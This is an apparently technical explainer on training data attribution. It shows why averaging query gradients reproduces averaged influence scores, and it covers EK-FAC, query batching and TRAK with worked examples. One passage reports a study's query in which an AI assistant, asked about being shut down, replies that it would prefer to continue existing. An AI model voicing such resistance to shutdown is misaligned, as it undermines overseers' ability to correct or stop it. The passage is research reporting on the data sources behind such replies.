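# Averaging Query Gradients to Attribute a Behavior Rate to Training Data

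## Influence scores and why many prompts need only one query gradient

Training data attribution is the study of how training examples affect a machine-learning model's behavior. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each training example. The direct way to measure one example's contribution is to retrain without it and compare the two models. Doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result from a model they already have. The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from robust statistics in the 1970s. According to Zhu and Cangelosi's *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang introduced it to deep learning.

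Influence functions usually explain one output at a time, but many practical questions are about a rate. For example, if a language model gives a harmful answer on 30% of 500 test prompts, we might want to know which training examples raised that figure. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) had a similar question in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* about a model fine-tuned on bad career advice. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time over 44 prompts, with ten completions each.

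Averaging the gradients of the 500 prompts and computing influence once gives exactly the same scores as computing influence for each prompt and averaging the results, provided that no non-linear operation is applied to the individual gradients.

### The influence formula

θ denotes the parameters, N the number of training examples, and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on example i. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The training gradient ∇ℓᵢ(θ) is the gradient of the loss on example i.

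The quantity to explain is the measurement function f(θ). *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for any number or numbers computed from the trained parameters, such as the loss on a test example. f only needs to be differentiable. Its gradient ∇f(θ) is the query gradient, and the query is the prompt and completion, or set of them, on which f depends. f can cover many prompts, as in the *Concept Influence* (2026) example of a sum of losses over a whole test set.

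For the harmful answers, the raw count of 150 in 500 will not do, because it moves in jumps and has no slope. The behavior rate will: take the probability that a sampled response to each prompt is harmful, and average over the prompts. (Averaging log-probabilities or log-odds instead gives a different f and can give a different ranking.)

Now give example i a little extra weight ε in training. The new parameters θ(ε) minimize

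(1/N) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) + ε ℓᵢ(θ).

At a minimum the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0,

where H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian: the second derivatives of the average training loss. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ). The chain rule carries this change in the parameters over to f, and the result is the influence score:

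score of example i = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

The rightmost factor, −∇ℓᵢ(θ), is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply and large where it is flat. The product with ∇f(θ) is the effect of that change on the measurement.

A positive score means that giving the example more weight raises f. If f is the rate of harmful answers, the examples with the largest positive scores are the suspected causes. Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is minus the score divided by N. In a training set of 10,000 examples, removing one with a score of 5 should lower the rate by 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points.

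Sign conventions differ between papers, so anyone reading a ranked list has to know which end holds the examples most responsible for the behavior. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula without the minus sign because it describes the effect of giving an example less weight. A footnote in the paper notes that this flips the sign of Koh and Liang's version.

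The usual procedure, as Zhu and Cangelosi describe it, first computes H⁻¹∇f(θ), the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), and then takes its dot product with each training gradient. Multiplying each training gradient by H⁻¹ instead would take far more computation, because there are far more training examples than queries. For a language model, H is far too large to invert and may have no inverse, so in practice researchers use an approximation of H such as EK-FAC, with a small constant called damping added to the diagonal. The argument that follows holds for any fixed matrix used in place of H⁻¹, regardless of how accurate the approximation is.

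### Three lines of proof, and a case in numbers

Let f₁, …, f_K be the measurement functions of K prompts and let f̄ be their average. Then:

1. ∇f̄ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇fₖ, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.
2. H⁻¹∇f̄ = (1/K) Σₖ H⁻¹∇fₖ, because multiplication by a matrix is linear.
3. −(H⁻¹∇f̄)ᵀ∇ℓᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ [−(H⁻¹∇fₖ)ᵀ∇ℓᵢ], because the dot product is linear.

The left side of the third line is the score of example i for the average measurement, and the right side is the average of its K separate scores. The proof does not require a converged model, a large K, or similar prompts. The same proof works with unequal weights, including negative ones, so a difference between two sets of prompts also needs only one query gradient.

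A two-parameter model with H = diag(4, 1) illustrates the formula. Its loss is four times as curved along the first parameter as along the second, and H⁻¹ divides the first coordinate by four. Prompt A has query gradient (4, 0) and prompt B has (0, 2). Three training examples have the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, −1). These vectors already include the formula's minus sign, so a positive score means that the training example raises the behavior.

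The IHVPs are (1, 0) for prompt A and (0, 2) for prompt B. The mean of the two query gradients is (2, 1), and its IHVP is (0.5, 1).

| Training vector | Score on prompt A | Score on prompt B | Average of the two | Score from the mean query gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The third example raises the behavior on prompt A and lowers it on prompt B by the same amount, so its score of zero is correct for the overall rate. But an example that has no effect on the behavior for either prompt would also score zero, and the mean query gradient can't distinguish the two because it doesn't give a separate score for each prompt. Someone who suspects that the prompts fall into different kinds can average the query gradients within each kind and run one query per kind.

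### Which steps can wait until after averaging

In practice, attribution methods multiply a gradient by H⁻¹ but also compress, rescale, and normalize it, and sometimes combine the scores by a rule other than the mean. By the proof, a step can safely come after averaging if and only if it is linear in the query gradient. A step S is linear if S(aq + br) = aS(q) + bS(r) for any two gradients q and r and any numbers a and b.

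Multiplying query gradients by a fixed matrix gives the same result whether it is done before or after averaging. This applies to the curvature correction. It also applies to random projection, which reduces the dimension of gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, as long as the same matrix is used for every query.

Any operation on the training gradients alone, even a crude one, also preserves the match between averaging query gradients and averaging scores, because it does not involve the query gradient. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize grammar, divides each score by the norm of the training gradient to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. In the example above, dividing by the lengths of the three training vectors gives scores of 0.5, about 1.06 and 0, whether one averages the query gradients or the scores.

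In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) keep only one bit, the sign, for each coordinate of a projected training gradient, along with a shared scale. They don't round the query gradient. Rounding the training gradients changes the scores, but a mean query still returns the exact average of the scores that the separate queries would return.

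Scaling each query gradient to length one fails the test. The software library Bergson, described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), has a command that averages the gradients from a set of prompts, with an option to normalize each gradient first. Bergson's *Pipeline Concepts* explains that normalizing before averaging gives every prompt equal weight in the mean's direction, while normalizing the mean afterward doesn't change the ranking.

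In the worked case, normalizing the query gradients (4, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the three scores are 0.25, 0.625 and −0.25. The third example, which was neutral before, now appears to suppress the behavior. Dividing the original mean (2, 1) by its length instead would only have multiplied every score by 0.447. Normalizing first can be reasonable, for instance when a few prompts have enormous gradients, but the result is no longer the gradient of the behavior rate.

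Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, has the same problem. Sindlinger and colleagues use it and subtract the score for an ungrammatical sentence from the score for its grammatical counterpart. With dot products, that difference would equal the score for a single query gradient, the difference of the two sentences' gradients. With cosine similarity, each gradient must be scaled to length one before the subtraction. The curvature correction must come before this scaling. Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* requires H⁻¹ᐟ² on both the query and the training side, whereas dot products need only H⁻¹ on the query side.

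That page also lists optimizer normalization as non-linear, which is a mistake. The operation divides each coordinate of a gradient by a number from the training optimizer's running record of squared gradients. If that record is fixed, the division is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which is linear, so it can be done before or after averaging. For example, with divisors 2 and 1, the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 2) become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their mean is (1, 1). Averaging first gives (2, 1), and dividing that also gives (1, 1). In practice, it still helps to divide before applying a random projection, because the projection mixes the coordinates and the divisors no longer match them.

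The identity can also fail, less obviously, when the matrix depends on the query. TrackStar, an influence method for large language models, fits its curvature matrix on a mixture of training and query gradients. The identity still holds if one matrix is fitted to all 500 prompts, but if each prompt gets its own matrix, no single mean gradient will reproduce the average score.

Taking a maximum over prompts also fails. Bergson offers a scoring mode that gives each training example its highest score on any query. In the worked case, all three examples tie with a maximum of 2, although the average ranked them clearly. A maximum finds examples that strongly influence at least one prompt, which is sometimes the goal, but it requires keeping every query gradient separate until the end.

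### Adding up training examples is a different operation

Influence scores can also be added across training examples, for instance to predict the effect of removing the 1,000 highest-scoring examples together. This prediction is approximate, whereas averaging query gradients is exact, even though both operations sum the same dot products.

The prompts are used to define f, which is measured after training is over. If f̄ is the average of 500 measurements, its change between any two models is the average of the 500 changes. This holds even if the change is measured by retraining the model instead of using the influence formula. Training examples affect the model during training, so the effect of removing two of them together need not be the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

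Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that influence scores add over a group because of the first-order approximation, and that the effects of real retraining do not generally add this way. For example, two nearly identical examples may each look influential, but adding both to a training set does little more than adding one, so the sum of their scores counts the same contribution twice.

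Their correction expands f to second order. If uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ) and u is the sum of the uᵢ over the group, the estimated effect of removing the group is

(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second contains a product for every pair of examples, positive when the two move the parameters in similar ways (assuming f curves upward in those directions). For m identical examples the first term grows with m and the second with m².

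Neglecting this term can make the sum overestimate or underestimate the true effect. When f is a loss, adding helpful duplicates lowers it by less than the sum predicts, and removing them raises it by more.

The averaging identity still holds with this refinement, because the second derivatives of an average are the average of the second derivatives. However, the mean query gradient alone is no longer enough, because the second term also depends on the average of H_f.

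How much the interactions matter depends on the group. Heo and colleagues built groups of similar examples for six combinations of dataset and small model, and compared the predictions with the results of retraining. With the plain sum, the rank correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero on the harder cases. Adding the interaction term raised it by as much as 0.67. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. The average score over seven tasks was 57.3 when they chose that 5% by summed influence, 63.0 when they chose it at random, and 66.9 when they included the interaction term.

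Summing influence scores works much better for random groups of training examples than for selected ones. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their library assume additive group effects, and they test the methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs when models train on random subsets of the data. Each prediction is a sum of scores. MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the entire training run, scored 0.983 for the small language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A sum would be unlikely to predict this well if interactions within random subsets were large. Sums are less reliable for a list of top-scoring examples, which is a selected group and often contains many near-duplicates.

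Sums over training examples can hide cancellation, just as averages over prompts can. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) observe that a group total near zero may come from members that all have little effect or from members with strong effects that oppose each other. They found that groups with a wider spread of scores tended to have larger prediction errors. They measured these errors against an idealized response that keeps the model close to its current parameters and outputs, so the finding is more relevant to the linear approximation than to retraining from scratch.

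### An exact average of inexact scores

By this identity, the mean query gradient gives exactly the average of the separate prompts' scores, so it predicts the effect of retraining no better than that average does. Averaging partly cancels errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't remove an error common to all the prompts, such as one from a bad curvature matrix.

The formula's derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss has positive curvature in every direction there. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate both conditions, and that the standard fixes make the formula estimate something other than the intended leave-one-out effect.

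Measured accuracy varies widely between methods. In the same GPT-2 test where MAGIC scored 0.983, Quirke and colleagues report 0.387 for SOURCE (which approximates the training run from a few saved checkpoints), 0.257 for influence functions with EK-FAC, and 0.184 for TrackStar. All four methods add up scores the same way, so most of the gap between MAGIC and the others must come from the scores themselves.

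Some of the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining comes from noise in the retraining. Two runs on identical data give different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing one example shifts the distribution of outcomes too little to detect without many repetitions. For example, removing an example with a score of 5 from a training set of 10,000 should change the rate over 500 prompts by 0.05 percentage points. A single answer flipping from harmless to harmful changes the observed rate by 0.2 points, so one retraining run can't confirm or refute the prediction.

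Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, question the comparison. They argue that when only the final model is available, gradient methods approximate the effect of training it a little further with or without the example. On tabular, image and text data, plain gradient similarity sometimes predicted the effects of further training well at first, but got worse as that training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never did as well as gradient similarity at its best.

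Even a score that predicts the results of retraining well may rank highly examples that a human reader would not expect. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences with a given grammatical construction, or all sentences bearing on a given fact, from the training data of small language models. They checked that the models then failed to learn the construction or fact, and tested whether influence scores from a model trained on all the data would identify the removed sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or the fact. Likewise, the training examples that score highest for a set of 500 harmful answers need not look harmful.

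## EK-FAC influence: one mean gradient compared with every training document

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute and invert directly, but the averaging identity holds for any fixed matrix used in place of H⁻¹. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which came out of research on faster training methods. The paper applies it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models previously studied with influence functions had about 300 million. It fits EK-FAC once per model and uses the same matrix for every query, as the identity requires.

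### Replacing the Hessian

Besides being too large and possibly having no inverse, the Hessian of a neural network may have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix

G = E[Jᵀ H_out J],

where J records how each output of the network changes with each parameter, H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the average runs over the training data. G treats the outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss in the outputs. It never has negative eigenvalues, so with the damping constant λ added to its diagonal it always has an inverse.

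With this substitution, the formula approximates a smaller adjustment to the trained model rather than retraining from scratch. The adjustment changes the loss on one example while a penalty keeps the outputs and parameters close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function. They expect it to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

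For a language model, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which one can estimate from gradients alone. The estimate comes from running the model on training text, sampling a next token at each position from the model's own predictions, and taking the gradient of the sampled tokens' log-probability. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used the actual next tokens in the text instead. In a check on one grammatical phenomenon, the two versions ranked 500,000 sentences almost identically (rank correlation 0.998).

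### One block per layer

G is still too large to compute with in full, so EK-FAC simplifies it in stages. It first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one square block of G for each layer.

Take a layer whose weight matrix W has P rows and M columns. It multiplies a vector of input activations a to produce a vector of outputs s. For one token, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product (ds)aᵀ, where ds is the gradient with respect to the outputs. If a and ds were statistically independent, the layer's block would be a Kronecker product of two covariance matrices:

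G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ds dsᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of A multiplies a full copy of S. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the block has 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million.

The method so far is K-FAC, an older approximation. EK-FAC corrects some of the error from assuming independence. Let the columns of Q_A and Q_S be the eigenvectors of A and S, which are the directions that each matrix stretches without turning. Pairing one eigenvector from each gives a direction in the space of the layer's weights, and K-FAC takes the curvature in that direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps these directions but estimates the curvature in each one from data, by averaging the squared component of the sampled gradients in that direction. These averages form a table Λ with as many entries as the layer has weights.

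This helps with transformers because the gradient for a passage is a sum over tokens that are not independent. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure the eigenvalues from the full summed gradients. This captures how correlations between tokens affect the curvature within each direction, but still loses correlations that link different directions. The practical benefit of the correction is unclear. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain from it in tests on small language models and used plain K-FAC.

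Grosse and colleagues also restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. Leaving out parameters drops coordinates from every gradient, which is a linear operation, so the identity still holds.

### The IHVP for one layer

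Let V be the query gradient for one layer, arranged in the same shape as W. The layer's IHVP is

Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ,

where ⊘ divides entry by entry and λ is added to every entry of Λ. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rotate. The product Q_Sᵀ V Q_A expresses the gradient as components along the eigenvector directions.
2. Divide. Each component is divided by its own damped eigenvalue.
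3. Rotate back. Multiplying by Q_S and Q_Aᵀ returns the result to the original coordinates.

Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to one tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue.

The rotations multiply V by fixed matrices, and the division scales each component by a fixed number. All three steps are therefore linear in V, so they need to be applied only once, to the mean query gradient.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and its eigenvector directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with measured eigenvalues 19 and 1. The mean eigenvalue is 10, so the damping is 1 and the divisors are 20 and 2. Damping hardly changes the result in the steep direction but halves it in the flat one. The query gradients are again (4, 0) for prompt A and (0, 2) for prompt B.

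| Query | Gradient | Components along (1, 1) and (1, −1) | After division | IHVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (4, 0) | 2 and 2 | 0.1 and 1 | (1.1, −0.9) |
| Prompt B | (0, 2) | 1 and −1 | 0.05 and −0.5 | (−0.45, 0.55) |
| Mean query gradient | (2, 1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.075 and 0.25 | (0.325, −0.175) |

In every column, the bottom row is the average of the two rows above it.

A document's score is the sum of one dot product per layer, so it can be split into contributions from each layer, and also from each token in the document. These contributions average over prompts just as the full score does, so a mean query can be used to find the passage in a document that contributes most to the rate. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading a token's contribution as the effect of deleting that token, because the gradient at each position also depends on the surrounding text.

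### What the original study measured

Grosse and colleagues mention the mean loss on a validation set as a possible measurement function, but their case studies each explain one piece of text. The measurement function is

f(θ) = log p(completion | prompt),

the sum of the log-probabilities of the completion's tokens. In one query, the prompt asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, and the completion says that it would prefer to continue existing. The most influential training sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal asks the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences mostly just shared short strings of words with the query.

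This measurement function describes how likely the model is to produce that exact reply, so the query is narrower than a behavior rate. A reply that refuses shutdown in different words has a different gradient and may have different influential documents.

Individual documents usually had small effects. Grosse and colleagues report influence on a scale where 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence to the training data raises the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence above 1. They conclude that the model learned these completions from many documents together.

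### Query batching

With EK-FAC, the IHVP takes little compute, but computing a gradient for every document in the training corpus still takes about as much as training the model did. Repeating that for each query would be infeasible, so Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

One was to filter the corpus first, keeping the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This excludes documents that influence the model through a common idea rather than common words, which are often the interesting ones. Filtering also makes it hard to average scores over a set of prompts, because each prompt gets its own list of candidates and many documents are scored for only some prompts.

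Their other approach, query batching, works because a training gradient doesn't depend on the query. The program computes each document's gradient once, takes its dot product with the IHVPs of all the queries, and discards it. Each IHVP is as large as the part of the model under study, so only a handful fit in memory.

Grosse and colleagues solve this by compressing each query's IHVP. For each layer, they replace the P × M matrix with a rank-32 approximation, a sum of 32 outer products. This requires storing 32(P + M) numbers instead of PM. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, storage falls from 4 million numbers to 160,000, so hundreds of compressed queries fit in memory at once. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed queries gave nearly the same scores as the full ones, and Grosse and colleagues call the error negligible.

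Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later measured the error on a much smaller model, with 124 million parameters. Using 32 queries and 4,656 training examples, they found a correlation of 0.96 between the scores from compressed and full queries. The correlation fell to 0.93 when they also split the EK-FAC matrices into four blocks, a further approximation they needed for their largest model.

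Low-rank compression is not linear, so it breaks the exact match between averaging gradients and averaging scores. Suppose that two queries have the IHVPs

[1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. Each has rank one, so rank-one compression loses nothing. Their average has 0.5 in both diagonal positions and has rank two, and rank-one compression would throw away half of it. Before the curvature correction, the rank of a query gradient in each layer is at most the number of tokens in the query. A mean over 500 prompts has no such low ceiling, so rank 32 may suit it less well than it suits a single prompt. But a mean query has no need for compression, since there is only one IHVP to store.

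*LoRIF* (2026) uses the same kind of compression on the training side, storing a low-rank version of each example's projected gradient. Averaging the queries remains exact, as it does with one-bit training gradients.

Query batching keeps a score for every pair of prompt and document, which averaging discards. Researchers can average those scores later, check whether a document helps on most prompts or just one, and find groups of prompts that depend on the same documents.

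### Per-prompt scores on reasoning questions

Ruis and colleagues needed this information because they wanted to know whether a language model answers simple mathematics questions by retrieving answers from its training data or by applying a procedure it has learned. They did not average gradients or scores across questions. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they scored 5 million documents against 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 control questions. They could go through the documents only once, and memory limited them to about 80 main questions.

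They then correlated the 5 million scores for each question with those for every other question. Reasoning questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, tended to have positively correlated scores. Scores for most pairs of factual questions were uncorrelated. So were most scores for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, which suggests that similar wording doesn't explain the positive correlations.

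The correlations also indicate when a mean query is a good summary. It probably is for the slope questions. Eight documents that show how to calculate a slope appeared a total of 51 times in the 35-billion-parameter model's top-100 lists for 20 questions. Documents that recur like this would also rank high for the mean query.

Each factual question, by contrast, depends mostly on its own documents. A document that scores 1 on one of 40 questions and 0 on the rest has the same average, 0.025, as a document that scores 0.025 on every question. Only the per-question scores show that the first document matters a lot for a single answer.

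Before comparing questions, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the information content of the completion, −log p(completion | prompt), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Long completions would otherwise tend to get larger scores, because their log-probabilities sum over more tokens. The divisor is fixed for each question, so dividing each query gradient by it before averaging would keep the identity exact. A 40-nat completion would then get a quarter of the weight of a 10-nat one.

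They also tested whether examples that influence log-probability also influence accuracy, which has no gradient. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples and ranked the examples by their influence on a set of 50 validation questions. After they removed the top 2,000 and retrained, accuracy on those questions averaged 0.38, compared with 0.57 after removing 2,000 at random. This supports using log-probability as a stand-in for the rate of correct answers, at least for finding influential examples. The evidence is weaker for new questions, because the same 50 were used for both ranking and testing.

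### One gradient for a grammatical phenomenon

For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* combines 307 to 462 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, into a single measurement function, then computes one query gradient from it. A pair's margin m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and its loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The study averages this loss within each type of pair, then gives every type equal weight.

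The loss is a nonlinear function of the margin m, but the nonlinearity is part of the measurement function, so the identity still holds. The loss weights each pair's margin gradient by σ(−m). A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while a pair with a margin of 3, which the model already gets right with confidence, has a weight of about 0.05. The query therefore gives more weight to pairs where the model is undecided or wrong.

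The researchers tested the averaged queries by removing the 60,000 top-scoring training sentences that did not themselves contain the phenomenon, training new models, and measuring accuracy on held-out pairs that had not been used in the query. For all 15 phenomena, accuracy fell further than it did after removing similar sentences at random, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The averaged queries were also specific, since removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3. The largest drops were mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned, so the size of a drop partly reflects how fragile the ability was.

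With 15 averaged queries, the researchers could still compare phenomena. Two phenomena from the same grammatical category shared 11.7% of their selected sentences on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena from different categories. But the researchers could not tell which pairs within a phenomenon a given sentence had helped.

Sindlinger and colleagues kept the queries separate to measure how often each query's top ten sentences contained the construction it tested. The best result was 86% for "there are" sentences with a quantifier, but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself".

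Their study also shows that averaging does not replace a well-chosen contrast. For reflexives, and for words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, ranking by influence on the grammatical sentence alone did not work well, so they had to subtract the influence on the ungrammatical sentence. Averaging over many grammatical sentences would cancel features that vary between them but keep those they share, such as ordinary English word order. The subtraction removes much of the influence from these shared features.

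### Dividing by the training gradient's norm

To keep sentences with large gradients from dominating, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* divides each score by the training gradient's norm, which it measures with the EK-FAC matrix:

rᵢ = qᵀBgᵢ / √(gᵢᵀBgᵢ),

where q is the query gradient, gᵢ is the training gradient of sentence i, and B is the damped EK-FAC approximation of H⁻¹. The denominator measures the size of the change that the sentence would make to the model, taking curvature into account.

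The query gradient appears only in the numerator, so the score is still linear in it, though no longer linear in the training gradient.

Cosine similarity also divides by the query's norm, √(qᵀBq), which differs from prompt to prompt. The table compares two training vectors in the two-input layer from earlier to show how much this can matter. Both vectors again include the minus sign from the influence formula.

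| Training vector | Average score | Divided by the training norm | Cosine with the mean query gradient | Average of the two cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| (6, 6) | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The vector (6, 6) has the higher average score only because it is long. Dividing by the training norm puts (2, 0) ahead, whether one averages the query gradients or the normalized scores. With cosines, the ranking depends on when one averages: (2, 0) ranks first when one uses the mean query gradient, but (6, 6) ranks first when one averages the separate cosines.

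A normalized score estimates a document's effect on the measurement function relative to its overall effect on the model, so the sum of normalized scores does not predict the effect of removing the documents. Ruis and colleagues used unnormalized document gradients to compare the size of influence across questions. They divided by the document gradient's norm only when ranking documents to read, to filter out some of the noise.

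That filtering can introduce its own bias. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top ten sentences for factual queries in their Wikipedia-trained model were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalization, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short sentence. Using a mean query would not fix the problem, because every prompt's score for a given sentence is divided by the same training norm.

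## TRAK and DsDm: averaging projected gradients over a target task

EK-FAC keeps the gradients at full size and simplifies the curvature matrix. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) instead compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers, which leaves a matrix small enough to invert directly. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed the method to score training examples for one output at a time. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) averages such scores over thousands of test questions to choose training data for language models.

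### Linear datamodels and the LDS

TRAK is a cheap substitute for a method called datamodeling. A linear datamodel predicts a measurement from the list of examples in the training set. It gives each example i a weight wᵢ and predicts

f(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S,

where f(S) is the measurement after training on the subset S and b is a constant. The direct way to find the weights is to train many models on random subsets, record f for each one, and fit a regression. This needs no gradients, but Park and colleagues estimate that it can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

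The scores from any attribution method can serve as the weights instead, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well they predict. To compute it, one draws m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training set, all the same size, and trains a model on each. The LDS for a test example is the Spearman rank correlation, across the m subsets, between the measurement f(S_j) and the sum of the scores of the examples in S_j. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and averaged the outputs of five models per subset to reduce the noise from training.

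The published LDS is the mean of correlations calculated separately for 2,000 test examples, so it doesn't show how well a method predicts a behavior rate. A test of the mean query would average the measurement over all the prompts for each retrained model, then correlate those averages with the summed scores from the mean query. The result could be higher than the usual LDS because noise that differs between prompts partly cancels, or lower if the prompts respond to the data in opposite ways and the average barely changes.

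### From a neural network to a logistic regression

For a classifier that gives the correct answer probability p, TRAK uses the log-odds f = log(p / (1 − p)) as its measurement function. The training loss −log p then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a logistic regression. TRAK replaces f with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

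This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. To make it small enough to work with, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P:

φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*).

The projected gradient φ(z) has k entries, between 1,000 and 20,000 in most of the experiments.

Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, which takes a single step of Newton's method from the full solution. TRAK uses a simplified version. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients φᵢ of the training examples, and let Q be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example i. The scores of all training examples for a query z are

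φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ.

This is the influence formula in another form. Multiplying the log-odds gradient of example i by 1 − pᵢ gives −∇ℓᵢ, the direction in which training on the example moves the parameters. ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the curvature matrix. Because ΦᵀΦ is a sum over the training set, not an average, the score already includes the division by N.

Park and colleagues tested each part of the formula on a set of cat and dog photographs, where the full method had an LDS of 0.499. Without Q, the LDS fell to 0.391. Without the matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, it fell to 0.056, so plain similarity between projected gradients predicted almost nothing. The full Newton formula weights each example inside the matrix by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Including those weights lowered the LDS to 0.403, so TRAK leaves them out.

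The last two steps are to average over M models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and to set small scores to zero. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, TRAK with 20 models reached an LDS of 0.271. An older form of influence function that uses only the network's last layer reached 0.037. Datamodels fitted to 5,000 models reached 0.199, but they can do better than TRAK with enough additional models.

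### One mean gradient for each model

In the single-model formula, only φ(z) depends on the query. The matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ is computed from the training data, so the average attribution scores over K prompts can be computed from one vector, the mean of their K projected gradients.

With M models, the score of example i becomes

[(1/M) Σₘ φₘ(z)ᵀ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹φₘ,ᵢ] × [(1/M) Σₘ (1 − pₘ,ᵢ)].

TRAK averages the two brackets separately and then multiplies them. The second bracket is a fixed number for each training example, so the score is still linear in the query gradients. *Curation Leaks* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on data selection, uses this order to write TRAK for a whole target set. It averages the unweighted scores over the targets and applies the training weights once at the end. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a variant that applies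 the two-bracket formula within small groups of models and then averages the groups' scores. This variant is also linear in the query gradients.

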